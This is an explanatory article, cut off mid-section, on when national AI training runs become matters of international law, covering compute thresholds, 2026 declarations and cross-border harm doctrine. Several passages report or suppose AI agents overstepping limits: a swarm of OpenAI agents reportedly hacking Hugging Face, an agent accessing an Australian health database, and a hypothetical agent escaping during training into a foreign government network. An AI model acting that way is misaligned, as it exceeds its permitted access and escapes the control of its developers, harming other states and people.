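# When a national AI training run becomes an international concern: thresholds, criteria and sovereignty over compute

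## What a training run is and who oversees it today

A training run is the computation that produces an AI model or develops an existing one further. Companies and public bodies carry out these runs in data centres. Depending on where they operate or sell, they must follow rules set by a country, an American state or the European Union. A growing number of governments, scientists and AI companies argue that the largest runs concern every country, because the resulting models could do damage far from the data centre. If they are right, someone has to decide which runs a state may treat as its own business and on which runs other states have a claim to be informed, consulted or obeyed. Most proposals do this with an oversight threshold, a stated condition that makes any run meeting it subject to a duty to some outside authority. The condition can be an amount of computation, an ability of the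 model or a level of risk.

### What the computation consists of

A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT or Claude, is essentially a very long list of numbers, called parameters or weights, which training adjusts. In pre-training, a program passes trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words) through the model in batches. After each batch, it shifts the parameters slightly in the direction that would have improved the model's prediction of the next token. In post-training, developers then adjust the same parameters using examples of good answers (fine-tuning) and reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and a scoring procedure reinforces whatever led to success.

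A training run uses specialised chips, and analysts usually measure a mixed stock of them in "H100-equivalents", after Nvidia's H100. Thousands of chips train a single model together and must constantly exchange results, so developers usually put them close together on a fast network, with enough power and cooling to run them. A frontier run is one at or near the largest scale or highest capability of its time.

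Lawmakers measure the size of a training run in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is roughly one addition or multiplication of two numbers. The EU's AI Act, as quoted by the law firm Pinsent Masons, defines an operation more broadly as "any mathematical operation or assignment involving floating-point numbers". Training compute is the total number of these operations over the whole run. The similar-looking term FLOP/s measures the speed of a chip or data centre.

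A common rule of thumb gives the total for pre-training:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

The 6 comes from about two operations per parameter per token to make the prediction and about four more to work out the correction. A model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training text therefore needs about 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP. An H100 chip has a peak speed of roughly 10^15 FLOP/s. If a real run achieves 40% of that, ten thousand chips need about a month to perform 10^25 operations, and between nine and ten months for 10^26. A developer can do this calculation before training starts, and the AI Act's recitals rely on that. Pinsent Masons report that the drafters reasoned that training takes so much planning that a provider should know in advance whether it will exceed the threshold.

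### Three senses of a "national" run

People use "national" to describe three kinds of training run. A state body, such as a defence ministry or a public laboratory, may train a model with its own staff and machines. A state may also back a firm by owning part of it, paying for the run or supplying the chips, while the firm's management runs the project. Or a private firm may train a model for commercial reasons in a data centre on the state's territory. This last arrangement can involve two states, the host state where the data centre is located and the home state where the developer is incorporated, and they may disagree about what should happen to the run.

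The question of international oversight arises for all three. The same operations on the same chips produce the same model, and a model that escapes control or helps someone build a weapon is equally dangerous to neighbouring countries whoever paid for its training. But an outside authority would have to deal with different parties. A private developer is already subject to some country's law, while a ministry answers to the same government that would have to let the inspectors in.

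### Thresholds in domestic law

The European Union has the lowest of the general thresholds. Under the current text of the AI Act, a general-purpose model carries "systemic risk" if it has "high impact capabilities", which the law presumes once cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 51*). The provision took effect on 2 August 2025 (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 51*). According to the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), the aim was to capture the most advanced models, which then came from a handful of companies.

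The figure creates only a presumption. A provider whose model exceeds it may argue that the model's actual capabilities pose no systemic risk, as Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) describes. The Commission may also designate a model that falls below the threshold, using criteria that include the number of parameters and the size or quality of the data, which Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 13* reproduces. It must amend the threshold when technical progress makes that necessary. The provider of a classified model must notify the Commission, test the model (including adversarially), assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. These rules apply only to models placed on the EU market, wherever the training took place. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* notes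 that they don't cover research and prototyping before a model is placed on the market.

California set its threshold ten times higher, defining a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). Governor Gavin Newsom signed the law, SB 53, on 29 September 2025, with an effective date of 1 January 2026, according to DLA Piper's *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025). The operation count includes the original run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification, so a developer cannot stay under the threshold by splitting the work into stages. Someone who has only begun a run also counts as a frontier developer if they intend to use that much computing power.

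Most of the duties, however, apply only when a model is released. A frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it deploys a new model. A small developer's report covers only basic information, such as the release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions. Large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million including affiliates, must also publish and follow a framework for managing "catastrophic risk". The statute defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, cyberattacks or serious crimes by a model without meaningful human supervision, or a model escaping the control of its developer or user. Large developers must also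 send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from their own internal use of frontier models, every three months unless they set another reasonable schedule. This requirement matters most for a model that no one outside the developer has used yet. Every frontier developer, large or small, must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it threatens imminent death or serious injury.

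New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, uses the same compute threshold as California's law, according to Davis Polk's *New York joins California*. It also imposes broadly the same duties, requiring transparency reports from all frontier developers and published safety protocols from large ones. Legislators originally defined "large" developers by compute too. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* says an amendment replaced that definition with California's $500 million revenue test and cut the maximum penalties by nine-tenths, so a developer now risks up to $1 million the first time it breaks the law and up to $3 million after that. A company that only hosts or builds on other people's models is not a frontier developer, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

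Illinois followed on 6 July 2026 with SB 315, the third such state law according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The heavier duties again fall on developers with revenue above $500 million, but the enrolled text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* applies the 10^26 threshold first. The law's new requirement is an annual independent audit of large developers, starting in 2028. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer must give the auditor unredacted versions of its published documents. The developer then has 30 days to post a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report. Developers must also report incidents within 72 hours.

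The federal government had a threshold before any of these states did. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to report planned and ongoing training above 10^26 operations, along with safety-test results and the steps taken to protect the model's weights. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the threshold was 10^23. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. His own order of 2 June 2026, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets a threshold based on capability instead. The director of the National Security Agency uses a classified benchmarking process to decide which models have strong enough cyber capabilities to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners.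 The scheme is voluntary, and the order expressly authorises no mandatory licensing.

Congress may yet restore a compute threshold. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill from July 2026, would cover only developers who train models using more than 10^26 operations, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). In November, the bill's sponsors were still rewriting the clause on how far it should displace state laws. In early December, Keith wrote in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026) that the United States still had no comprehensive federal legislation on AI.

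Only a handful of models exceeded 10^26 FLOP when the law firm Crowell & Moring surveyed the state laws. The firm's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* cites projections of about 30 by 2027 and over 200 by 2030, so the laws will cover many more developers if legislators keep this threshold. California's Department of Technology must recommend by January 2027, and every year after that, whether to change it. The laws require developers to disclose, assess and report, mostly at or after release, but none requires them to ask permission before starting a run.

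They also fit private companies much better than governments. The Illinois definition of a "person" who can be a frontier developer lists individuals, businesses and other nongovernmental groups, which seems to leave out a run by a state body. Both Illinois and California exclude lawful federal activity from their definitions of "catastrophic risk". Article 51 would hardly affect a ministry that trained a model in Europe and never put it on the market. A state-backed firm that relied on public money and sold little would probably escape the heavier American duties, however large its run. An international rule that copied these definitions would miss most of the runs that states control most directly.

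### The proposal for an international threshold

The best-known early proposal is OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), by Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, then three of the company's leaders. They argued that AI systems far beyond human experts would eventually need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN-linked body that inspects nuclear facilities. Any effort above a certain threshold of capability, or of resources such as compute, would come under an international authority with power to inspect systems, require audits, test compliance with safety standards and restrict deployment. "Any effort" would include those of ministries and state-backed firms as well as other companies. The proposal gives no figure for the threshold. The agency would focus on existential risk and leave questions such as what an AI may say to individual countries,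 while developers below the threshold would remain free of licences and audits. Companies would first adopt the requirements voluntarily, and individual countries would then implement them. The domestic laws of 2025 and 2026 are a partial version of that second step.

Three years later, OpenAI proposed something looser. In *Built for broad benefit*, published on 8 June, Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), called for an international organisation to help coordinate the leading AI efforts and reduce catastrophic risk. One of its goals would be to let the world act together, "including slowing frontier development when needed". They proposed no threshold or inspectors, so it is unclear which runs the organisation would deal with and whether it could compel anyone.

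Anthropic, the maker of Claude, had published its own statement, *When AI builds itself*, four days earlier. It proposes no watchdog, though some of the press treated the two statements as the same call, as in Gizmodo's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog*. Anthropic's statement argues that the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier development, and that this would require several well-resourced laboratories in several countries to do so together, each able to verify that the others had stopped. Anthropic expects that it would join such a pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did so. The statement acknowledges that training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos, and that any agreement would have to settle what triggers a pause, what ends it and who adjudicates. An oversight threshold would specify the trigger,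 but Anthropic does not offer one.

Both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public that month, according to Semafor's *OpenAI files for IPO amid intensifying AI race*, so a reader may discount their statements. But others share their view. In July, more than 1,200 employees of frontier AI companies signed a statement urging the US government to back an international effort to build the technical and governance tools for controlling the pace of automated AI development. According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, the signatories disagreed about what form those tools should take, but the statement made clear that they do not exist yet. By September, OpenAI was advocating compatible international standards for when development should slow or stop, in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, an essay by its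 head of global affairs, Lehane (2026). He wanted the American rules to depend on capability, and again named no international threshold.

No treaty known by autumn 2026 contains such a threshold either. The closest is the EU's 10^25 presumption, which applies in 27 countries under a single law. But those countries made it for their own common market, and it gives other states no say over a training run.

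## Domestic jurisdiction and international concern

Without a treaty on training runs, a government that wants a say in another country's run has to rely on general international law, which starts from each state's freedom to manage its own affairs. Article 2(7) of the UN Charter bars the UN from intervening in matters "essentially within the domestic jurisdiction of any state". Domestic jurisdiction, or *domaine réservé*, covers everything that international law leaves a state free to decide alone.

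Article 2(7) of the UN Charter restrains only the UN. A separate customary rule, the principle of non-intervention, prohibits states from coercing one another over domestic matters. The article has one exception, for Security Council enforcement measures under Chapter VII to deal with threats to the peace. Its drafters did not list domestic matters or say who should settle disputes about what counts as one. They also dropped the wording in the Covenant of the League of Nations, the UN's predecessor, that left international law to determine whether a matter was domestic. Lawyers still usually begin with the League court's 1923 answer to that question.

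### The Tunis and Morocco opinion

In November 1921, France and the authorities of its protectorates in Tunisia and Morocco issued decrees giving French nationality to many people born there who had a locally born parent. Some of these people were British subjects, including many Maltese in Tunisia, and they now faced French military service. Britain protested and, when France refused arbitration, took the dispute to the Council of the League of Nations. France replied that nationality was solely a domestic matter. The Council asked the Permanent Court of International Justice, the forerunner of the International Court of Justice, whether France was right.

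The judges called this "an essentially relative question" whose answer depends on "the development of international relations". As international law then stood, they thought, nationality was in principle a domestic matter. But a state may have made promises to other states that limit its freedom even in a domestic field, and international law then governs the dispute to that extent. Britain and France both relied on treaties about the protectorates, and neither could settle alone what those treaties meant, so the dispute was not solely domestic. The judges never decided who was right about the decrees, and the two governments later settled the matter between themselves.

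The opinion gives advocates of international oversight less support than the phrase about "development" suggests. The judges accepted that a matter could very closely concern the interests of several states and still be domestic, so long as international law did not regulate it. Advocates therefore have to identify a rule of international law that applies, not just show that a frontier model could affect every country. But whether a matter is domestic can change as states make new rules, and can differ between two states that have accepted different obligations. A training run that is a domestic matter for France today might no longer be one in 2030, while a similar run in China might still be domestic.

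### The case that training is domestic

A government that wants to keep others out of its training runs can cite good authority, starting with the *Lotus* case of 1927. The French steamer Lotus collided with a Turkish ship on the high seas, killing eight Turkish nationals. When the Lotus reached Constantinople, Turkey prosecuted the French officer who had been on watch. France argued that Turkey needed a rule permitting the prosecution. The Permanent Court split evenly, and its president's casting vote decided the case for Turkey. The majority held that restrictions on the independence of states "cannot therefore be presumed". France therefore had to find a rule that forbade the prosecution, and it failed to do so.

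On this reasoning, a state needs no permission for a training run of any size. A state that objects must show that international law prohibits the run, and no general prohibition exists. The judges also held that a state may not exercise its power on another's territory without a rule allowing it, so it may not send uninvited inspectors into a data centre there.

Even if a frontier model is dangerous enough to be more like a weapon than a factory, this rule arguably still covers it. In *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986), the United States had armed and trained the contras, rebels fighting the Nicaraguan government, and justified this partly by claiming that Nicaragua had built up a larger army than it needed for defence. The International Court of Justice answered that no rules limit a sovereign state's level of armaments except those it has accepted, "by treaty or otherwise", and that this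 holds for all states without exception. Nicaragua's neighbours had reason to fear its army, but their fear created no legal limit. If a state may build an army that frightens its neighbours, it's hard to see why it should need their consent to train a model that might become a weapon but has mostly civilian uses.

The judges in that case also said that non-intervention protects a state's choice of political, economic, social and cultural system, and its foreign policy. A decision to build a national AI industry falls well within that description.

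However, these cases prove less than a government might want. In *Lotus*, the court let Turkey apply its law to the conduct of a man aboard a French ship because the effects fell on a Turkish one. The EU also relies on a connection to its own territory when it imposes duties on any model placed on its market, wherever the developer trained it. Under *Lotus*, a government can therefore keep foreign inspectors out of the data centre, but the developer can still be subject to foreign law. States reversed the specific outcome of *Lotus* in the 1958 Convention on the High Seas, which allowed only the ship's flag state or the officer's own state to prosecute after a collision. This is the kind of development the 1923 judges had in mind.

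The comparison with armaments has a different weakness. The judges were discussing the size of an army under its government's command, whereas AI agents have already left their test environments on their own. *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), a review of that autumn's UN meetings by New York University's Center on International Cooperation, recounts how a swarm of OpenAI's agents hacked the software platform Hugging Face in July. It adds that Australia's prime minister disclosed in September that an OpenAI agent had accessed a government database of health statistics. Such events look more like industrial accidents than arms build-ups, and a state's freedom to arm itself doesn't cancel its duty to prevent harm abroad.

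Neither judgment stops other states from asking questions. In *Nicaragua*, the judges treated coercion as the defining element of a forbidden intervention. Requesting notice of a large run or publicly criticising one coerces nobody, so domestic jurisdiction is a poor defence against either, though it is a good defence against a foreign veto.

### How a matter leaves the domestic sphere

The simplest way for a matter to leave the domestic sphere is by treaty. A state that ratifies a treaty gives the other parties a legal claim on the matters it covers. In its 1923 judgment on the steamship Wimbledon, the Permanent Court called the ability to make such commitments an attribute of sovereignty. A treaty binds only its parties, and many allow a party to withdraw, so a matter can return to the domestic sphere. A state can also bind itself by a public promise if it intends to be bound. In 1974,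 the International Court of Justice held France to its public statements that it would stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere. A declaration about AI could therefore in principle create obligations without being a treaty, but its wording would have to show that intention.

Customary law develops more slowly. A customary rule forms when states generally follow a practice because they believe the law requires it. In the *North Sea Continental Shelf* cases of 1969, the International Court of Justice asked for practice that was extensive and virtually uniform, and that included the states whose interests the rule specially affected. For frontier training, these are above all the United States and China. On the usual view, a rule also doesn't bind a state that persistently objected while it was forming. A few dozen governments without large AI developers therefore can't create a customary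 rule that binds the two countries with most of those developers.

Once the Security Council finds a threat to the peace, it can make binding demands under Chapter VII without the consent of the state concerned, and the exception in Article 2(7) removes the defence of domestic jurisdiction. In resolution 1540 of 2004, it required every state to pass laws keeping weapons of mass destruction away from non-state groups. In resolution 1696 of 2006, it demanded that Iran suspend uranium enrichment, including research and development. The Iranian case is the closer parallel to a training run, because enrichment is also a technical process on a state's own territory with both civilian and military uses, and Iran claimed a right to it.

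But a resolution of this kind needs nine of the Council's fifteen votes and no veto from Britain, China, France, Russia or the United States. The Council could therefore act against a training run in a middle-sized country, but almost certainly not against one in the United States or China unless that government agreed.

States can treat a matter as a political concern of their own long before they can compel another state to act on it. In 1946, India complained to the UN General Assembly about South Africa's treatment of people of Indian origin. South Africa invoked Article 2(7), but the Assembly debated the complaint anyway and continued to debate South Africa's racial policies for decades. The Security Council did not impose a mandatory arms embargo until 1977.

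### International concern and common concern of humankind

"International concern" is a useful term for this intermediate status. A matter is of international concern when other states have a recognised claim to be informed about it, consulted on it or obeyed. These claims differ greatly in strength. A government could agree to tell other states about a dangerous training run and still refuse to delay it, or agree to attend an emergency meeting and ignore what the others said there. The recognition may be legal or only political, and for AI almost all of it so far is political.

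The phrase resembles "common concern of humankind", which has a narrower history. States used that expression in the preambles of two treaties of 1992, for climate change in the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change and for the conservation of species and ecosystems in the Convention on Biological Diversity. It means that everyone has an interest in protecting something and that states should cooperate to do so. It doesn't transfer control, and the biodiversity convention expressly confirms each state's sovereign rights over its own biological resources. (The "common heritage of mankind" goes further. States apply it to the deep seabed, which none of them may claim.)

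The difference matters for training runs because a government can call the safety of advanced AI a common concern without giving anyone a claim about a particular run. It might fund research, attend summits and support shared standards while telling its neighbours nothing about what its own laboratories are training. An oversight threshold would make an identifiable run an international concern and give identifiable parties a claim concerning it. The main declarations of 2026 don't use the phrase "common concern of humankind", but much of their language expresses that kind of general concern.

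### What governments accepted before 2026

In November 2023, 28 governments, including those of the two leading AI powers, the United States and China, signed the Bletchley Declaration at a British summit on AI safety. They agreed that many risks from AI are international by nature and therefore best managed through cooperation between states, according to Silicon's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023). But they also agreed that each country would write its own risk-based policies, which might differ with national circumstances and law.

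The agreement soon weakened. At the Paris summit in February 2025, the United States and Britain refused to sign a statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI. NBC Los Angeles' *U.S. and Britain snub international AI accord in Paris* quotes a British spokesperson complaining that it lacked practical clarity on global governance and didn't deal with the harder questions of national security. The United States gave no clear reason until February 2026, when Michael Kratsios, the White House's technology adviser, said that it "totally" rejected global governance of AI, as The Telegraph India's *We reject global AI governance* reports.

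### The Call for Control of Frontier AI Models

On 21 September 2026, Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), a one-page appeal with 22 signatories. They include the president of the European Commission and leaders or foreign ministers of 20 states, among them Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore, South Africa, Kenya and the United Arab Emirates. The United States, China, Britain and France did not sign (Hindustan Times, 2026).

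The signatories asked companies for mandatory pre-deployment testing with independent evaluators, and asked governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also asked UN members to "explore creating" an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross capability thresholds. Støre compared the proposed institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026).

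This last request comes closest to treating a frontier model as a matter of international concern, because a model reaching some level of ability in one country would give other countries a reason to meet. But the states would only consult one another, since the signatories did not propose giving the meeting power to stop anything. They left the thresholds undefined, so nobody can yet tell which models would qualify. They also asked for testing before deployment rather than before or during training, so the tests would largely miss models that developers keep for internal use.

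The leaders went further than the requests in one sentence, which says that AI must be "developed and used in line with international law". Development includes training, but they did not say which rules they meant. A reluctant state would argue that existing law permits nearly all training, so the sentence changes little until states agree on new rules.

Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, gave the simplest reason for signing when he said that the risks cross borders, so effective safeguards need international cooperation (*Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*, The Straits Times). That is a good political argument, but the 1923 judges would have classed it as an interest of states rather than a rule of international law.

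Matthias Spielkamp, who runs the Berlin civil-rights group AlgorithmWatch, argues in cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI* that a global agreement would take years to negotiate while AI companies carried on, and that the EU and the American government could already hold them accountable under European AI law and existing laws against hacking. He may well be right about the leading private companies, since nearly all of them want access to those markets, but his remedy doesn't address a training run by a state that neither the EU nor the United States can fine.

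### The Security Council and the two AI powers

Two days after the Call, France used its presidency of the Security Council to hold the Council's first meeting devoted to safety risks from increasingly capable AI. According to the Center on International Cooperation, French officials argued that AI was making expertise in cyber, biological and chemical attacks easier to obtain, which would bring it within the Council's responsibility for peace and security. Accepting that argument would be the first step towards Chapter VII. The Council would still need to find that a specific situation threatened the peace, and it made no such finding at the meeting.

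MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump’s ‘Superintelligence’ Push to UN Security Council* reports that Kratsios, answering for the United States, rejected "any attempt to construct a globalist scheme of control for superintelligence", the Trump administration's preferred word for AI. He told the other governments that Americans' representatives would regulate on Americans' behalf, and said, "You should do the same for your people." Yeni Şafak's *US 'totally rejects' globalist controls on superintelligence at UN* adds that he saw no reason to pause development or constrain it with new global structures. This is a clear claim of domestic jurisdiction, although Kratsios put it as policy rather than law. He supported international dialogue so long as it did not "drift" towards governance.

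China took a different position. The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026) summarises its statement to the Council as a call for shared global governance, and The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) describes it as not opposed to international oversight within the UN. Yet China signed neither the Call nor the later Paris declaration. Its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 helps to explain why. In it, the Chinese government asked for UN discussions on an international institution for AI, but insisted on respect for national sovereignty and every country's equal right to develop AI, and opposed exclusive groups that hold other countries back. China seems to object more to limits set by other governments, such as American chip export controls, than to international rules. At the UN it would help to write the rules,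 and in the Security Council it could veto them. It is hard to tell how much oversight of its own training runs China would accept, because nobody has yet put a concrete proposal to it.

### The US–China channel

After President Trump's summit with Xi Jinping, the White House announced a regular dialogue between the United States and China on the risks and benefits of AI, and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. The two countries thereby made a concession to each other that neither had offered to the rest of the world. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, compares the channel to the "red telephone" of the Cold War, as others had done, and points out that nobody has said which incidents would qualify or what each side would have to tell the other.

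A government that agrees to such a channel accepts that some events in its own AI sector are the other government's business, at least once something has gone wrong. The concession is narrow, since only two countries benefit and a training run that goes as planned would presumably never come up. Despite its modest wording, it may still contribute to a customary rule, because these are the states whose practice matters most for any such rule, and a working channel would be conduct, not just a statement. For a rule to form, the practice would have to spread to other countries, and states would have to use the channel from a sense of obligation, whereas the two have so far treated it as a convenience between rivals.

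In November, Trump and Xi reached a further understanding in China that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, described it to an interviewer, but VOA reports that it appeared in no written statement from the talks. The understanding covers how armies use AI, not how anyone trains it. At a summit in Shenzhen that month, Trump said he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI but added that "we have to watch it".

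### The Paris Call

France published a longer declaration, the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (Élysée, 2026), on 9 November after an online meeting of about 50 political leaders, company executives and researchers. The signatories wrote that frontier models "transcend national borders in their development, deployment and impact" and that their risks are therefore "inherently global". This is the broadest claim of international concern in any of the year's declarations. The word "development" extends it to the making of a model as well as its use.

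The commitments that follow are much more cautious. Under the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government of the Netherlands, 2026), "competent national authorities" establish or recognise safety standards and oversee compliance throughout a model's life. Governments would align how they classify incidents and share timely information about serious ones. They agreed only to explore whether an international "cooperation mechanism would help". They also recognised that the law should clarify who is responsible for large-scale damage, including damage across borders.

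In the promise most relevant to training, the developers who signed committed to building in ways to shut down the models they control, "including during training and internal use". Governments therefore have a written statement from OpenAI and Anthropic that a run should be stoppable. The text doesn't give any government, including the developer's own, the power to order a stop.

Sources disagree on how many states signed. BetaKit, reporting Canada's announcement, names Canada, Bahrain, Finland, France, Norway and the Netherlands. Al Bayan's *ماكرون يدفع نحو تشديد الرقابة على الذكاء الاصطناعي* gives the same six and mentions Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone only as participants in the meeting. The Dutch government's page, dated the next day, lists all nine as signatories. The three may have joined late, or an official may have merged two lists. Japan's position would be similar whether or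 not it signed, since its prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, stressed after the meeting that states could take different approaches to monitoring models, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026). Britain plans to put AI high on the agenda when it chairs the G20 in 2027, according to the same report.

Bessent took part for the United States, ABC Color reports, but neither the United States nor China signed the declaration, and neither did Google or Meta. Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law and technology scholar at the University of Ottawa, told Global News (*Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?*) that he had nothing against the contents, but that voluntary standards had failed before and would fail again without regulators to follow them up. The declaration is also hard to read as a binding promise like the one France made about nuclear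 tests, because the lack of regulators and the amount left for later exploration suggest that the governments did not mean to bind themselves.

### The Bridgetown summit

The last of the year's meetings, on 23 November in Barbados, took up unequal access to AI, which the others had mostly mentioned only in passing. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that the host, Prime Minister Mia Mottley, wanted every country to have the chance to build, test and use AI on its own terms. She also said participants had urged support for an international initiative to keep frontier models under human control. The summit's Call to Action asked governments, companies and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in the Global South, and participants proposed regional pools of chips.

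Mottley's two points are compatible if the threshold is high enough. A small country can want outside control over a handful of training runs in California or Beijing and none over its own. But the two points would conflict if the threshold were low or froze the present distribution of computing power, and many governments would then have the same reason as China to defend domestic jurisdiction.

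At the summit, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked member states for a framework within a year, with independent oversight. Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026) describes the framework he wants as "globally inclusive". His request carries political weight, but he isn't a state, so it adds nothing to state practice unless states act on it.

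### How far the practice has moved the line

In the General Assembly's debate of September 2026, 128 of 194 statements mentioned AI, compared with five delegations four years earlier, according to the Center on International Cooperation. International relations have developed in the ordinary sense of the 1923 phrase, but no treaty, customary rule or Security Council decision covers training as such, and the state with the strongest AI companies has publicly rejected the idea of one. Under the 1923 test, a training run that harms nobody abroad is therefore still a domestic matter in law.

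Political recognition has gone further, mainly on sharing information. The Call, the Paris declaration and the US–China channel all rest on the idea that a government should tell others about serious AI incidents, and the United States accepts this even in its dealings with China. Support for consultation is weaker and comes largely from the signatories of the Call, who asked only that states explore it. No government has agreed to let another state or an international body decide whether a run may start or continue.

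### Three invented runs

Suppose a ministry of culture pays a university to train a model with 7 billion parameters on 2 trillion tokens, mostly in the national language. That takes about 8.4 × 10^22 FLOP, less than a hundredth of the EU's threshold. A neighbouring government complains that the model will teach a hostile version of the two countries' shared history to a minority on its side of the border. The complaint may be sincere, and the run may closely concern the neighbour, but the run remains a domestic matter unless the two states have a treaty on the subject, as Britain and France had. None of the 2026 declarations affects it, since they deal with frontier models, and Mottley's principle supports it. Treating the run as domestic would be harder to defend if the university had started from the weights of a frontier model, because the resulting model might be large even though the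 run was small.

Suppose a private US company plans a training run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP in a host state that has signed the Paris Call. Both states may regulate the company. A third country, whose banks and hospitals would be exposed to the model, asks for the safety evaluations and a three-month delay. It has no legal right to either. It can remind the host state of that state's political commitments to publish non-sensitive findings and share information about serious incidents, and it can set conditions for selling the finished model on its own market. It can expect the United States to give the same answer that Kratsios gave the Security Council.

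If an agent breaks out during training and enters the third country's government network, that country has a much stronger case. It can complain of an injury on its own territory and ask whether the host state took reasonable care to prevent it. The run then becomes an international matter only after the damage has happened, which is late if the damage is large.

Finally, suppose a defence ministry secretly trains a model for cyberattacks at 10^27 FLOP, in a sealed facility, and never intends to sell it. *Nicaragua* fits this run better than the other two, because the run adds to a state's military strength and the state has accepted no limit. The Call's demand for testing is addressed to companies. Under the Paris declaration, oversight belongs to national authorities, so the ministry's own government would supervise the run. The understanding between Trump and Xi would apply, if at all,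 only once the armed forces used the model to make decisions. Other countries would also gain little from a claim to be informed if they didn't know the run existed.

Yet many people would consider this the most dangerous of the three. Only the Security Council could demand that the ministry stop, and a permanent member would veto a demand against itself. The Council could in theory make the demand of any other state, as it did of Iran in 2006. But it then had reports from the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors had visited Iranian facilities for years under a treaty that Iran had ratified. For a training run, the Council would have no inspectors to consult and would have to find a threat to the peace in a computation that the government denied was taking place.

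## Cross-border harm as the criterion

For the judges of 1923, a matter left the domestic sphere only when a rule of international law applied to it. A general rule would do, even one that never mentions AI. The best candidate is the duty to prevent harm to other countries, which courts first worked out in disputes over pollution and naval mines. An advocate of international oversight can argue from it as follows:

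1. A state must use due diligence to prevent activities under its jurisdiction or control from causing significant harm abroad. Due diligence means reasonable effort, not a guaranteed result.
2. The duty extends to activities with only a low probability of causing harm, if the harm would be disastrous.
3. Some training runs carry a risk of this kind.
4. The state responsible for such a run must therefore assess the risk, notify the countries exposed to it and consult them.

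If this is right, other countries have a claim before any harm occurs, such as an agent breaking into their networks.

### Where the duty comes from

In the 1920s and 1930s, fumes from a smelter at Trail, in British Columbia, damaged crops and forests across the border in Washington State. Canada and the United States took the dispute to arbitration. The *Trail Smelter* award of 1941 held that no state may use its territory, or let others use it, to cause serious injury by fumes in another country, provided there is clear and convincing evidence of the injury. The award held Canada responsible for the conduct of a private company, much as a government might be held responsible for an AI developer on its territory. But Canada had agreed to the arbitration, and the damage had already happened.

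In 1946, two British destroyers struck mines in Albanian waters and more than 40 sailors died. Britain could not prove that Albania had laid the mines. In the *Corfu Channel* case in 1949, the International Court of Justice still held Albania responsible, because Albania must have known about the mines and had warned nobody. The judges said that a state must not knowingly let others use its territory "for acts contrary to the rights of other States".

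In 2001, the International Law Commission, the UN's expert body for developing and codifying international law, turned this case law into 19 draft articles on preventing harm from hazardous activities. The articles define the relevant risk to include "a low probability of causing disastrous transboundary harm" as well as a high probability of significant harm (International Law Commission, 2001). "Significant" means more than detectable, but not necessarily serious. The harm must have a real effect on something like health, industry or property, and be measurable by objective standards. Risk is judged by what a properly informed observer knew or should have known, so a developer's ignorance is no excuse, but a state isn't responsible for harm that nobody could have foreseen.

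In its July 2025 advisory opinion on climate change, the International Court of Justice applied the duty to prevent cross-border harm to the global climate, rejecting the argument that the duty covers only direct harm from one country to another. The court repeated that states must "employ all means reasonably available to them" but need not succeed. States with greater capabilities must do more. Foster's *Stringent due diligence under customary international law* summarizes the opinion as requiring more care when harm is more probable and more serious.

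The duty concerns effort, so a careful government owes nothing under it even if disaster follows. Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, argues that AI policy has neglected this side of the problem, and looks to nuclear liability and pooled compensation funds for ways to pay victims in other countries.

### What a government would have to do

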